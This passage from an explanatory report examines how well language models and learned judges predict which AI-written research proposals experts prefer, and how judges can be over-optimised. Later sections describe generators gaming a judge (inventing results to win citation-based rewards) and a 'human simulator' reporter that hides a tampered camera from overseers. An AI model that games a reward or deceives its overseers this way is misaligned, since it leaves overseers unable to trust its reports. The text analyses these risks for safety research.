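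The human check is stronger than in most of the earlier cases, because people review every flagged proposal before the Foundation excludes it. They disagreed with the algorithms on 38% of these proposals, so they were not just approving the list. But they presumably knew that the algorithms had flagged every proposal they saw, which may have made them harsher. The Foundation could avoid this by mixing in some unflagged proposals without saying which they were, much as Dawes did with applicants at Oregon.

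It would also help to know how many of the 46 reinstated proposals won funding. If they were as good as the rest, two or three should have won. Even if none did, that would be weak evidence that the algorithms were right, because 46 average proposals would produce no winners about 8% of the time. The 76 rejected proposals would have included about four winners if they had been average. They were presumably worse, but nobody can tell by how much, because no specialist reviewed them. To find out, the Foundation would have to send some of each round's rejects to peer review and combine the results over several years.

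The filter saves a modest amount of work. It removed 76 of 714 proposals, or about 11%. If each would have gone to three specialists, that saves 228 reviews, but the two human reviewers had to make 244 checks between them. The Foundation gains only if a check is much quicker than a review, or if checkers are easier to find than specialists. Both seem likely, though a quicker check is also more likely to miss a good proposal.

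Science|Business reports that the Foundation's own evaluators are sceptical. It calls the idea contentious because language models cannot understand proposals or explain their decisions. Whether the models understand proposals is hard to test, and it matters less than whether they reject the right ones. But if they give no reason for flagging a proposal, the human reviewers have nothing specific to check, and a rejected applicant can't learn what to fix.

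The screening appears to have continued after the pilot. According to fundsforNGOs, which publishes grant notices, a call that closed in November 2025 used algorithmic analysis together with two human evaluators to decide whether a proposal's content was eligible. The next call opened on 17 September 2026, and the timetable from the "la Caixa" Foundation (2026) again includes an eligibility stage, in November and December, before the first selection round. By then many applicants will probably have used a language model to help write their proposals, and some may have asked one to make their proposal look more like past winners.

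## Predicting which AI-written research proposals experts prefer

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote every proposal in TASTE, the benchmark that Baig and colleagues built through Anthropic's fellowship programme. The safety researchers who judged the proposals saw only a short plan for each, with no author and no results, so the labels reflect their opinion of both the idea and how the model presented it.

### Where the proposals came from

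Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that full-time researchers had pitched to Anthropic's fellows. For each one, Opus 4.6 wrote a question that might have prompted it. The team discarded the weaker questions and added some of its own, ending up with 45. One question was what research would help when a defence does well on benchmarks but new attacks still get through.

Opus 4.6 wrote 80 proposals for each question, graded them, and kept the best of every four. An AI agent then picked three of the remaining 20. It looked for variety and for similarity to the 93 human proposals, because the team had found such similarity to be a rough sign of quality. Opus 4.6 then polished each selected proposal ten times and chose the best version. This produced 135 proposals of about 250 words each.

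The selection probably made the benchmark harder for language models than for people. Opus 4.6 had removed most of the proposals it could detect as weak, so the remaining differences in quality were largely ones it had missed. Other language models may well miss them too. Selection probably had a similar effect on the Oregon admissions committee's ratings.

In an informal trial in December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two proposals written by an earlier system in the fellowship's real selection round. One came last and the other 37th out of 74. None of the selectors noticed that an AI had written them.

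### Ten researchers, before and after talking

Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 (a typical language-model idea) to 5 (worthy of a full-time researcher). For each question, four of them scored the three proposals, and each stated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. About 14% of all scores were 4 or 5.

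Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher with the two in the other pair, so partners who had persuaded each other could not inflate the figure. The table shows how often researchers in different pairs preferred the same one of two proposals for a question.

| Stated confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
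| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

The headline improvement in agreement, from 53% to 68%, compares all judgements before discussion with only the most confident ones afterwards. Across all judgements, agreement fell slightly after discussion. Discussion may still have helped researchers work out which of their opinions deserved confidence.

Even the rise from 59% to 68% among confident judgements could be due to chance. The 68% comes from 58 comparisons, so the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 80%. When Baig and colleagues averaged the partners' scores from before the discussion, agreement was only 57%, so discussion seems to have done more than cancel out random errors. They also report that each of the seven researchers who still had strong-confidence preferences showed higher agreement after discussion and filtering. But six of them had eight comparisons or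 fewer, and agreement for the seventh, who supplied more than half of the total, rose only from 59% to 62%.

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had a language model classify the main cause of each of 129 disagreements. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal; in 6%, both found the text confusing; and in 9%, one did not know about relevant earlier work. A conversation can clear up all three problems.

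In 23% of cases, though, the researchers disagreed about what would happen, such as whether a technique would still work in new settings. In another 21%, they weighted importance, novelty and feasibility differently. One researcher liked a proposal because it was a simple first step, while the partner thought it was "just executing the prompt". They understood each other by the end and mostly kept their rankings. An experiment could settle whether a technique works in new settings, but more labels from the same researchers could not. There may be no right way to weight the criteria, so someone training an imitation model has to decide whose weights it should learn.

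### Choosing the 92 pairs

For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. The two proposals could answer different questions, because everyone used the same scale. These criteria gave 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. Limiting each proposal to ten appearances left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. Only 18 pairs compared proposals for the same question.

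The two filters keep the clearer cases. When researchers compared proposals for the same question after discussion, 18 of 285 comparisons (about 6%) passed both. A model used to sort AI-written research would also need to handle the other 94%, on which experts barely agree.

The labels also reflect the taste of very few people. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, another supplied 27, and four of the ten researchers supplied none.

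For many pairs, no other researcher had scored both proposals. To estimate how well a human would do, Baig and colleagues therefore drew a score for each proposal separately, choosing at random between the two researchers who had not discussed it with the person who supplied the label. Leaving out ties, the proposal with the higher score matched the label 77% of the time, over 85 pairs.

The 77% is therefore what one would get by asking different people to score each proposal. It may be too low, since some people score more harshly than others. When Baig and colleagues used only researchers who had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%, but that covered only 50 pairs. The estimate could also be too high, since it falls to about 70% without the four proposals that appear most often. The team also examined 24 combinations of confidence, discussion, score gap and type of pair, and the benchmark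 uses the filters with the highest agreement, so some of that agreement may be luck.

### Nineteen language models, mostly near chance

No model in the main test was trained on the researchers' labels. Baig and colleagues gave 19 existing language models the instructions the researchers had received and asked for the probability that a particular researcher had scored one proposal above the other. They averaged the answers over both orders of the proposals, with and without the original questions. The scores therefore measure the models' existing ability to judge proposals and are not an upper bound on what training might achieve.

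Claude Fable 5 did best with 60%, followed by Kimi K3 with 59% and Grok 4.5 with 58%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 41%. The newest model tested, Claude Opus 5, came out in July 2026 and scored 51%.

This ranking is close to what guessing would produce. The 19 scores average 52%, with a standard deviation of about 5.1 points. If every model had guessed independently, the standard deviation would have been about 5.2 points, and the highest score would have been about 60% on average.

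The evidence that Fable 5 was not guessing is somewhat better. It scored 48% when set to reason briefly and 60% when set to reason at length. When it scored proposals one at a time, the same change took it from 46% to 58%. It also got 69% of the 74 pairs from different questions right when it could see the questions. Baig and colleagues report many such subset results, so this one needs repeating on new pairs.

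### What the models responded to

Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' answers a lot, by an average of 25 percentage points in the worst case. Models that were more sensitive to order also tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.46), even though the scoring averaged over both orders. Because the order of the proposals is not a valid reason to prefer one, developers can test for this proxy without consulting experts.

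The models also gave too much weight to whether a proposal answered its question. Researchers and models received the same instructions, which told them to concentrate on the content of the idea instead. On the 18 pairs that shared a question, most models did worse than chance when they could see the question, and Fable 5 got only 31% right. According to a classifier, 42% of the models' written explanations for such pairs based the choice mainly on how well the proposals answered the question, compared with 5% for other pairs.

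Baig and colleagues then ran a contrastive evaluation by hiding the question. On the shared-question pairs, the average accuracy of five leading models rose by 17 percentage points, from about 29% to 47%, which is still no better than guessing. Accuracy on the other pairs did not change. Removing the misleading cue prevented one kind of mistake, but it did not enable the models to recognise what the researchers liked.

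The models may already have had some of the information needed to predict the researchers' preferences. When Baig and colleagues asked the same five models which proposal in each pair was more important, the answers correlated closely with the models' own overall preferences (0.56 to 0.83) but only weakly with the researchers' (0.07 to 0.23). The models' novelty ratings, however, correlated with the researchers' preferences at 0.36 to 0.51 and had little relation to the models' own.

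If those ratings roughly follow bell curves, always choosing the proposal that a model rated more novel would have matched the researchers about 65% to 72% of the time, more often than any of the 19 models did when asked for a verdict. Dawes thought that experts knew what to look for but combined the information badly, and these models may have the same weakness.

The pattern was found after the fact, in pairs that reuse the same few proposals, so it may not hold elsewhere. If it does, a model trained on TASTE's labels could approach the human score mostly by picking the more novel idea. A high score would then not show that the model could tell whether an experiment would answer its research question. A developer could check for this by testing the model on pairs of proposals that seem equally novel.

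### Showing the models past judgements

Baig and colleagues also tried putting examples in the prompt. A model saw the proposals, scores and comments for 30 of the questions, then predicted preferences on pairs from the other 15. Three such splits covered all 92 pairs. Compared with the instructions alone, the examples raised Kimi K3's accuracy from 59% to 66% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 48% to 54%, but lowered Opus 5's from 51% to 41%. A six-point change is only about six of the 92 pairs.

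The explanations often relied on simple observations about which techniques and settings a researcher liked. In one, an idea's predicted score was lower partly because the idea used synthetic data and the researcher had marked down a similar proposal. Baig and colleagues called these heuristics flawed and left the examples out of the main test.

Such a rule might predict that one researcher's preferences quite accurately, as simple rules did for some of the Novartis chemists. But if someone used the prediction to choose research, a good project that uses synthetic data would lose out. We also can't be sure that the models followed the rules they wrote down, any more than the chemists did.

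### Training on one researcher's ratings

*TIGER* had far more labels from fewer people. Two doctoral students each rated 2,000 AI-written ideas on a scale from −2 to 2, with five ideas for each of 400 real requests for research ideas.

For each student, the team adapted a separate copy of the language model Qwen3.8-27B to give every idea a score. Training mostly compares the five ideas for one request. It converts the five scores r into shares that add up to one,

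share of idea i = e^(rᵢ/T) / (e^(r₁/T) + … + e^(r₅/T)),

where T is a constant, set to 0.5, that controls how strongly the shares favour the highest score. It does the same with the student's ratings and adjusts the model to bring the two sets of shares together. As with MolSkill, only the differences between scores matter, so this part of the training cannot reward the model for liking a particular kind of request. A smaller term in the training makes the scores themselves resemble the ratings.

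The team kept 80 requests out of the training. On pairs of ideas from those requests, the first student's model picked the student's preferred idea 76.6% of the time, close to the 80% for the second student's model. Both figures are slightly optimistic, because the team also used those 80 requests to choose which version of each model to keep.

Much of what the models learned was common to both students. The second student's model predicted the first student's choices 74.7% of the time, two points less than the first student's own model. The first student's model predicted the second student's choices five points less often than the second student's own model did. Models trained on language models' ratings were worse at predicting the first student's choices, with accuracies between 54% and 67%.

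Because the ideas in a pair answer the same request, a preference for certain topics can't explain much of this accuracy. But the ideas came from five language models of very different strength, from the small Qwen3-8B to GPT-5.6 Sol, apparently with one idea from each per request. If a student always preferred the strongest model's idea, that idea would appear in four of the ten possible pairs. A judge that recognised the model's style and guessed on the other six pairs would be right 70% of the time, much as knowing the hospital was enough to do well on the pneumonia test. Testing the judge on several ideas from the same model would show whether it can do more than recognise which model wrote an idea. All of TASTE's proposals came from one model, which may be partly why TASTE is harder.

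### Learning from fifteen comparisons

Few researchers would rate 2,000 ideas. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used only 15 comparisons from each of seven researchers who work on quantum algorithms, and kept another ten from each for testing.

In their method, a language model scores each proposal from 0 to 3 on six criteria: generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity. The preference between proposals A and B then depends on

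U = w₁(A₁ − B₁) + … + w₆(A₆ − B₆) + adjustments from rules,

where A₁ and B₁ are the two scores on the first criterion and w₁ is its weight. The method predicts A if U is positive. A rule can add or subtract something in particular circumstances, such as when a proposal combines certain features. Everyone shares the same six scores, but each researcher can have different weights and extra rules.

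The method uses "hindsight" before it takes account of any individual's preferences. Fan and colleagues reconstructed the proposals from published papers, so they could look up the results and later citations. A "teacher" model uses this information to find scoring errors and rewrite the scoring instructions. Under one revision, a new arrangement of known methods should usually score 2 for novelty rather than 3. An automatic check rejects instructions that reveal a particular paper's outcome, and the team keeps a revision only if it improves results on other proposals. The shared weights and rules come from the majority votes of three language models that also had access to the later evidence.

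The personal version then adjusts the weights to fit a researcher's 15 comparisons. It adds a personal rule only if the rule corrects at least one wrong prediction on those comparisons without making any correct prediction wrong.

On the test comparisons, the method scored 0.693, while a language model with the 15 examples in its prompt scored 0.479. The scoring gives more weight to choices the researcher was confident about, and it counts an answer only if it is right with A and B in both orders. Requiring both answers to be right exaggerates the gap. Swapping A and B reverses the sign of U, so the method always gives consistent answers and would score about 0.5 by guessing. A prompted model that guessed independently each time would score about 0.25.

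The method scored 0.680 before it had learned anything about the individual researcher, so the 15 comparisons added only 0.013, or about one more correct prediction across all 70 test comparisons. The gain was larger with a weaker language model, from 0.538 to 0.613, though the score went up and down as comparisons accumulated.

Two of the researchers made opposite choices on five of the same ten pairs. The shared version could not predict both choices correctly on any of those five, while the personal versions did so on three. With the personal versions, accuracy rose from four out of ten to eight for one researcher but fell from seven to six for the other.

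Restricting the judge to six scores and some explicit rules makes it easier to inspect than *TIGER*'s network. It could still favour certain topics, since a rule could pick out a type of research and the pairs often compare different subjects within quantum computing. Comparing proposals on the same subject would help test for this. The researchers may also have recognised some of the papers and remembered which became influential. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not control what the language models knew from their original training.

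### Whether preferred ideas make better research

Experts can prefer a proposal that doesn't lead to useful results. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, cites work by Si and colleagues in which experts, judging blind, rated language models' ideas as more novel than people's. The models' advantage disappeared once researchers had carried out the ideas. This is consistent with the TASTE researchers' disagreements, many of which were about how experiments would turn out.

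In Kanke's own study, six language models each read seven recent papers on language processing, once alone and once as a team. For each paper, they proposed five cheap experiments, set a threshold for each result, predicted whether the result would pass it, and ranked the five. Separate AI agents then attempted every experiment, including the lowest-ranked ones. This avoids the selective labels problem almost entirely, which few of the studies described so far could do.

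Three language models judged the results, and two others searched for earlier work. Together they found 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way.

The models showed little skill in choosing among their own ideas. Their top choice was the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would have been, but Kanke found no evidence that it did better than the experiment the model had written down first. The models' forecasts were better than assuming the same success rate for every experiment. A fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the descriptions of the experiments, forecast about as well.

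No human researcher rated the experiments, so the study can't show whether agreement with researchers correlates with quality. "Valuable" here means judged valuable by language models, and two of the three auditors were also among the six models that made the proposals.

The study does show how an experiment's outcome can mislead. Among sound experiments, 25% of those from GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol passed their thresholds, compared with 52% of those from Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. But Astra and Sol usually set stricter tests, and they proposed two-thirds of the experiments that were not obvious. In one case, four experiments supported the same hypothesis, but one failed because its threshold was eight percentage points, while the other three had a threshold of five. A judge trained to predict which experiments pass could learn to favour easy tests.

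In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) used the research that people later did as their standard for AI-written proposals. They gave AI agents the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and collected more than 90,000 proposals from six language models. They then compared the proposals with papers from the same areas published between January and August 2026.

To compare ideas, a language model summarised each one under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Each 2026 paper then received a score for how much of it matched at least one of the most similar proposals, with extra weight for headings on which matches were rare. By this measure, the agents' proposals matched the 2026 papers only 18% as well as the papers matched one another, compared with 26% for the literature they cited. Agents found the same problems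 as people much more often than the same approaches.

A proposal that matches no published paper might be bad or ahead of its time. Zhong and colleagues therefore asked experts to review proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The experts gave the worst ratings to proposals whose ideas appeared in no 2026 paper, which suggests that unusual proposals were mostly weaker, at least in the experts' opinion. But experts may mark down an idea because it is unfamiliar, and the published papers reflect what researchers chose to work on, some of which may not matter in the long run.

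Matching has other limits as a measure of judgement. Even the 2026 papers matched one another on only 11% to 14% of the weighted headings, so a good idea would often match very little. Models trained before 2026 matched more human ideas than later models did, which would be surprising if the measure mainly reflected research skill.

The direct test of TASTE would be to carry out both proposals in each pair and have a panel judge the results without knowing which proposal the experts preferred. The seed projects allowed for one or two researchers, four months and $15,000 a month of computing. At that rate, the 50 proposals in the benchmark would cost about $3 million in computing alone. Testing only a few pairs on which the experts strongly agreed would cost much less, and AI agents could run small versions of the experiments first, as they did for Kanke.

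## Using a learned judge to select and train AI-written proposals

The language models in TASTE compared existing proposals. A laboratory that wanted a lot of safety research could also have an AI system write hundreds of proposals and keep the one a learned judge scores highest, or train the system to write proposals the judge scores highly. The judge's mistakes would have more effect when it selects from hundreds of proposals than when it compares existing ones, and more still when it is used for training.

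### How selection finds a judge's mistakes

Suppose that a judge's score is a proposal's true quality plus an error, and that quality and error are independent and follow bell curves of the same width. If a candidate scores above average, half of the difference is error, on average. The best-scoring of ten candidates will on average score about 2.2 points above the mean, where a point is one standard deviation of quality, but its quality will be only about 1.1 points above the mean. With 1,000 candidates, the figures are 4.6 and 2.3. On average, the winner is worse than its score suggests, but choosing from more candidates still raises its quality.

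Selecting proposals with a learned judge stops helping if some of the judge's scoring errors are much larger than any real difference in quality. For example, one proposal in 1,000 might contain a persuasive mistake, such as a confident argument that a broken measurement is reliable, and the judge might score these proposals above all others.

A filter that passes the top 200 of a fixed pool of 1,000 proposals lets through one containing the mistake on average, or 0.5% of those that pass. If an AI system writes 100 candidates and a developer keeps only the best-scoring one, that candidate contains the mistake about 10% of the time. With 1,000 candidates, the figure is 63%.

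Training has a stronger effect than selection because it changes what the system writes. If about one proposal in a thousand contains the mistake at first, and each round of training doubles the odds, about half of all proposals will contain it after ten rounds and 99.9% after twenty. The judge's average score rises throughout, but the experts' opinion of the proposals eventually falls. This is over-optimisation, which also produced the impossible molecules at Novartis.

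### Haiku writes plans and Opus plays the expert

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tried this kind of training on safety research. They collected about 360 project proposals from two programmes for new safety researchers. For each proposal, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to write a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment, which one person could finish in about a week.

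The expert was a stronger language model, Claude Opus 4.5. It wrote a detailed critique of each plan, then scored the plan on a scale where 0 meant the work of an uninformed outsider, 50 the work of a median safety researcher, and 100 the work of a world-class safety researcher.

To find out how much Haiku could improve, Ye and Benton first trained it directly on Opus's scores. This took on the order of 100,000 reviews and raised the average score by 18 points. They then trained Haiku on the scores of a learned judge, which was another copy of Haiku, to measure how much of that gain was possible with far fewer reviews.

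Ye and Benton tried three kinds of judge. The untuned judge had only the same grading instructions as Opus. The prompted judge had instructions based on Opus's reviews, and the fine-tuned judge was trained on the reviews themselves. They also repeated the experiment with short stories, using the small model Qwen3-8B as writer and judge and Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert.

| Judge | Share of possible gain, research plans | Share of possible gain, stories |
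|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 39% | 8% |
| Prompted | About 35%, with 30 times fewer reviews | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned | 100%, with 10 times fewer reviews | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer |

For the research plans, 39% of the possible gain is about seven points. This figure overstates how useful the untuned judge is, because Ye and Benton used Opus's scores to decide when to stop training. They checked the plans every 50 to 100 training steps and reported the last version before Opus's average score fell. A developer without an expert to consult would probably have trained for too long and ended up with worse plans.

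### Stopping, asking again and updating the judge

The procedure for the prompted judge went as follows:

1. Haiku wrote a set of plans, and Opus reviewed them.
2. Opus turned ten of its reviews into a scoring guide for the judge. It did this several times, and Ye and Benton combined the three guides that agreed best with Opus on other plans.
3. Haiku trained on the judge's scores for 50 steps.
4. Opus scored 100 new plans. If its average score had not fallen significantly, Haiku went back to step 3. If it had, training stopped and the procedure began again from step 1, using Haiku's latest plans.

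Ye and Benton stopped at the first clear fall because they had found over-optimisation hard to reverse. They used most of the reviews to check for over-optimisation and to choose between scoring guides, since writing a guide needed only ten reviews.

Updating the guide did not help much. Haiku made little progress after the first version, and the prompted judge did no better than the untuned one. Ye and Benton suggest that new instructions can do little to correct a judge once a generator has adapted to it, and that a more capable model may gain less from being told how to grade.

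The fine-tuned judge learned to reproduce Opus's critiques as well as its scores. For research plans, the cheaper of two versions started with 3,000 reviews and received another 1,500 after every 250 steps. Because this judge held up better, Ye and Benton updated it on a fixed schedule instead of waiting for Opus's scores to fall.

An experiment with the stories shows why the later reviews mattered. Ye and Benton trained a fresh copy of the writer with each of three fine-tuned judges, taken from successive rounds. All three judges agreed with Opus about equally well on stories by the untrained writer, but after several hundred steps of training, the judges from later rounds agreed with it more. The second- and third-round judges recovered the whole gain, but the first-round judge, which had seen only the untrained writer's stories, did not.

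Testing the three judges on the original stories would have given a developer no reason to prefer the later ones. Held-out accuracy is even less useful here than in the earlier cases, because the writing that exposes a judge's mistakes does not exist until a generator has trained on that judge's scores.

### When a training step should help

Ye and Benton also derive a rule for when training on a judge's score will please the expert. Let R be the expert's score for a plan, and let A be the amount by which the judge's score exceeds its average for plans on the same proposal. Suppose that a small training step changes the probability of each plan in proportion to A. The expert's average score then changes by approximately

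η × average of (R × A),

where η is the size of the step. Because A averages zero, this is the covariance of the two scores. A step should help if the judge and the expert tend to favour the same plans among those the generator is writing now.

In the story experiments, the rule nearly always predicted improvement, even when the expert's score was falling. Ye and Benton suggest that some failures appear suddenly, such as stories becoming incoherent or far too long. The rule assumes small steps and can account for a bad habit only once the habit appears in the sample. A developer who tracks agreement between judge and expert will therefore get some warning of over-optimisation, but not always in time.

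Over-optimisation was more sudden for the research plans than for the stories, and further rounds of fine-tuning often did not noticeably improve the judge's agreement with Opus. Even so, Haiku recovered the whole gain on the plans, so it is harder to say how much the fresh reviews contributed.

### Judges trained on scores alone

In the story experiment, Ye and Benton also trained a judge to predict Opus's score without learning from its critiques. It had as many reviews as the largest version of the fine-tuned judge, but over-optimisation began within 200 steps in every round. Each update restored the judge's agreement with Opus on the current stories, but it quickly fell again.

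Many different rules can reproduce the same scores. If better stories tend to have shorter sentences, a judge can predict the scores partly from sentence length, and training on the scores alone won't correct this. Written critiques should rule out some of these proxies because they include reasons, such as a good plot or a cliché. Consistent with this, judges trained on Opus's comments without its scores did as well as judges trained on both, given the same number of reviews.

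Another possible explanation is that writing a critique before giving a score makes a judge harder to fool. The successful judges did this, whereas the one trained on scores produced a number directly. Separating the two explanations would require training a judge that writes critiques but learns only from the scores.

If the critiques are what helped, developers should ask experts for their reasons. TASTE collected comments as well as scores, while *TIGER* trained on ratings alone. But people's comments may be less useful than Opus's, because people may describe their own criteria as poorly as the Novartis chemists did.

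### What the stand-in expert leaves untested

Recovering 100% of the gain means that Opus scored Haiku's plans as highly as if Haiku had trained on Opus's own scores. No human researcher rated the plans for the study, and nobody ran the experiments. If Opus gives too much credit to plans that list many control conditions, training on its scores, or on those of a perfect copy, would teach Haiku to list them. The method's success would look the same whether or not Opus was right about what makes a good plan. This is a concern because most language models in TASTE were close to chance at predicting which proposals safety researchers preferred.

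Opus is probably easier to imitate than a group of people because it is one judge with one set of tastes, while the researchers in TASTE often disagreed even after discussing a proposal. Its judgements still vary, though, and Opus 4.1's scores for the same story had a standard deviation of four or five points. Boredom also doesn't affect its reviews. At half an hour per plan, one person would need about nine months of full-time work to write the 3,000 reviews used to start training the cheaper fine-tuned version.

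Perhaps the most important difference is that the expert in these experiments was stronger than the system it supervised. Ye and Benton deliberately studied the case where experts can judge each output well but cannot judge enough of them. If the generator were stronger than the expert, it could make mistakes that the expert would miss, and the judge would learn from fresh reviews to miss them too.

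Ye and Benton acknowledge that a language model is a simplified substitute for human experts. They also ran each method only once or twice because training is expensive.

### A generator rewarded for predicted citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained their judge on citations instead of an expert's opinion. They paired papers from the same field and period, and the judge learned to predict from the titles and abstracts which paper had more citations. The training data contained 720,341 pairs.

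After training, a small version of the judge chose correctly for 77.3% of new pairs of papers, up from 58.1% before. An answer counted only if it was right with the papers in both orders. Training also helped when the two papers shared an author or had very similar topics, which makes it less likely that the judge relied only on famous names or popular subjects.

Tong and colleagues then used this judge to train a generator, which read a recent paper and wrote eight proposals for follow-up studies, each with a title and abstract. The judge compared all 28 pairs, and each proposal's reward was the share of its seven comparisons that it won.

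After training, the larger of two generators beat its untrained version 81.5% of the time, by majority vote of three other language models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro). None of the three was used in training, so the result cannot come from a quirk peculiar to the judge that trained the generator.

But the three models were asked the same question as the judge, which paper would have more citations, so they were only partly independent of the reward. If a generator had learned to make ideas sound important, the judge and all three models could pick its ideas for that reason.

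The generator may have learned mostly to write what language models in general predict will be cited. In the team's own comparison, a generator trained with a judge that had never learned from citations still beat its untrained version 73.0% of the time. About three-quarters of the improvement over a 50% win rate therefore required no citation data, although the share was nearer 60% when the starting papers were newer.

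Tong and colleagues defend the vote by noting that the three models together identified the more-cited paper in 84.4% of real pairs. But the researchers who wrote those papers had not been trained on a judge's score. The judge and the voters could do equally well on real papers and still share a weakness that a model would exploit only after training on that score.

One such opportunity arises because the generator writes abstracts as if for finished papers, so it can include results from experiments that nobody has run. In one example, the untrained generator claimed to have shown that its method worked on reasoning and coding tasks. Abstracts of real papers usually report real results, and impressive results probably attract citations, so the generator could raise its score by inventing better ones. Removing all claimed results from the abstracts before the judge compares them would prevent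 this.

Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation relies on language models and that no one tested the ideas experimentally. The study therefore gives good evidence that a model can learn to predict citations, but much weaker evidence that training on those predictions produces better research.

### Choices checked by running the code

In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), from Meta and two British universities, chose a problem with measurable results. They worked with an AI agent that writes programs to train machine-learning models. The agent can write a program much faster than it can run one, so it can propose many more programs than it can try.

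At each step, the agent wrote 15 candidate programs. A language model compared them two at a time in a knockout tournament, and the agent ran only the winner. This judge could see earlier programs and their scores. It served the same purpose as a learned judge, but it was not an imitation model because it had not been trained on anyone's labels.

The agent had 24 hours on one graphics processor for each of 20 tasks. Foster and colleagues graded the final programs against answers the agent never saw, on a scale where 1 is the best published result. They repeated each task ten times.

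| How the agent chose among 15 candidates | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| Judge that reads the candidates | 0.711 |
| Judge that also sees small pilot experiments | 0.729 |
| Running every candidate and keeping the best on validation data | 0.748 |

Reading the candidates achieved about 42% of the improvement that came from running them all, and adding pilot experiments raised this to about 70%. The extra runs in the last row did not have to fit into the 24 hours, so that row shows an upper limit, not a practical alternative. A run with either judge beat a run without one about 59% of the time, but both 95% confidence intervals extended down almost to 50%, so the improvements are uncertain.

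These judges faced less pressure than the one Tong and colleagues used. The agent picked the best of 15 at each step but did not learn from the judge's choices, so it could not get better at fooling the judge. If a program was worse than it looked, that would also show when the agent ran it.

In a separate test on 1,000 pairs of past programs, leading models chose the better program 65–67% of the time by reading alone. With five minutes of pilot experiments, accuracy was 78.5%, and with four hours it was 84.0%. Some of the shortcuts used in the pilots, such as running a candidate on only part of the data, made them less reliable. A pilot is a proxy for the full experiment, but its errors may differ from those of a reader impressed by the proposal.

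Safety research can use the same kind of check if a project has a measurable aim, such as detecting more attacks on a model. The check is much harder to apply to a proposal to find out whether a future AI system will be honest, because no quick test gives the answer.

### Human simulators and direct translators

A learned judge that knows more than the experts might recognise a flaw they would miss. Whether it would then mark the proposal down depends on what it learned to report in training.

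Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, studied this problem with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond. A model predicts what a camera in the vault will show after each possible series of actions. People say which of the predicted videos look good, and the system uses their judgements to choose its actions. Some of its plans may be too complicated for anyone to follow, and one might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The video would look fine, although the model must have worked out what would happen to the camera to predict the video.

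The obvious remedy is to add a question-answering part, which Christiano and colleagues call the reporter. Developers could train it on simple cases where people know whether the diamond is safe, then ask it about complicated ones.

Two kinds of reporter would pass this training. A "direct translator" puts what the model has worked out into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer. The two agree on the training cases if people label them all correctly, but if people make even one mistake, the human simulator fits the labels better because it makes the same mistake. The two disagree when the diamond has gone but everything looks normal.

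The human simulator estimates P(y=1|x), the chance that the expert approves proposal x, while a direct translator would give its best estimate of P(s=1|x), the chance that the proposal is sound. An imitation model is trained to be a human simulator. The difference does not matter for proposals that experts judge correctly, but when a proposal has a flaw that experts would miss, a better imitation model will assign a higher probability to their approval.

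The argument leaves open which reporter training would produce if the labels were perfect. Christiano and colleagues think it plausible that direct translation would be the most natural solution, since the model already has to represent the situation. They look for methods that work even in the worst case, so they reject a method if they can find one believable way for it to fail, even an unlikely one. Their argument also assumes that the model contains the relevant knowledge. A small judge may contain no information about whether an experiment would work, and then a reporter would have nothing to translate.

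A developer could test whether a learned judge is acting as a human simulator by giving it proposals with flaws that only a few specialists can find. The judge is acting as one if it can explain a flaw when asked about it directly, but still gives the proposal the high score that ordinary reviewers would give.

### Why errors may gather where reviewers miss them

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British government's AI Security Institute, considers what would happen if AI agents did most of the research on whether their successors are safe. It argues that this could produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment even if the agents were not secretly working against people.

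The argument starts with tasks that have no clear test of success and that people systematically misjudge, such as deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a much more capable one. Agents trained on human approval of such work learn to produce work that people approve of, so any remaining errors will tend to be ones people do not notice.

Suppose a set of reports contains 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers remove 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. That leaves 8 obvious errors and 18 subtle ones. The review was worthwhile, because the total fell from 100 to 26. But the share of errors that are subtle rose from 20% to 69%, and a second review of the same kind would find far fewer errors.

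The calculation supports the paper's claim that the remaining errors would be hard to find, but not its claim that there would be more of them than in human research. Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons to expect more errors. Agents may make strange mistakes that reviewers are not used to looking for, and their arguments may later become too difficult for people to follow. Agents also produce so much work that reviewers may have to hurry.

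Agents' errors may also be more alike than people's, because many agents share training. Suppose ten studies each conclude that a new AI system is safe, and each has a 30% chance of being wrong. If the errors were independent, all ten would be wrong about six times in a million. But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, that chance is at least 5%. A learned judge could make this worse by selecting ten proposals that share an assumption it scores highly.

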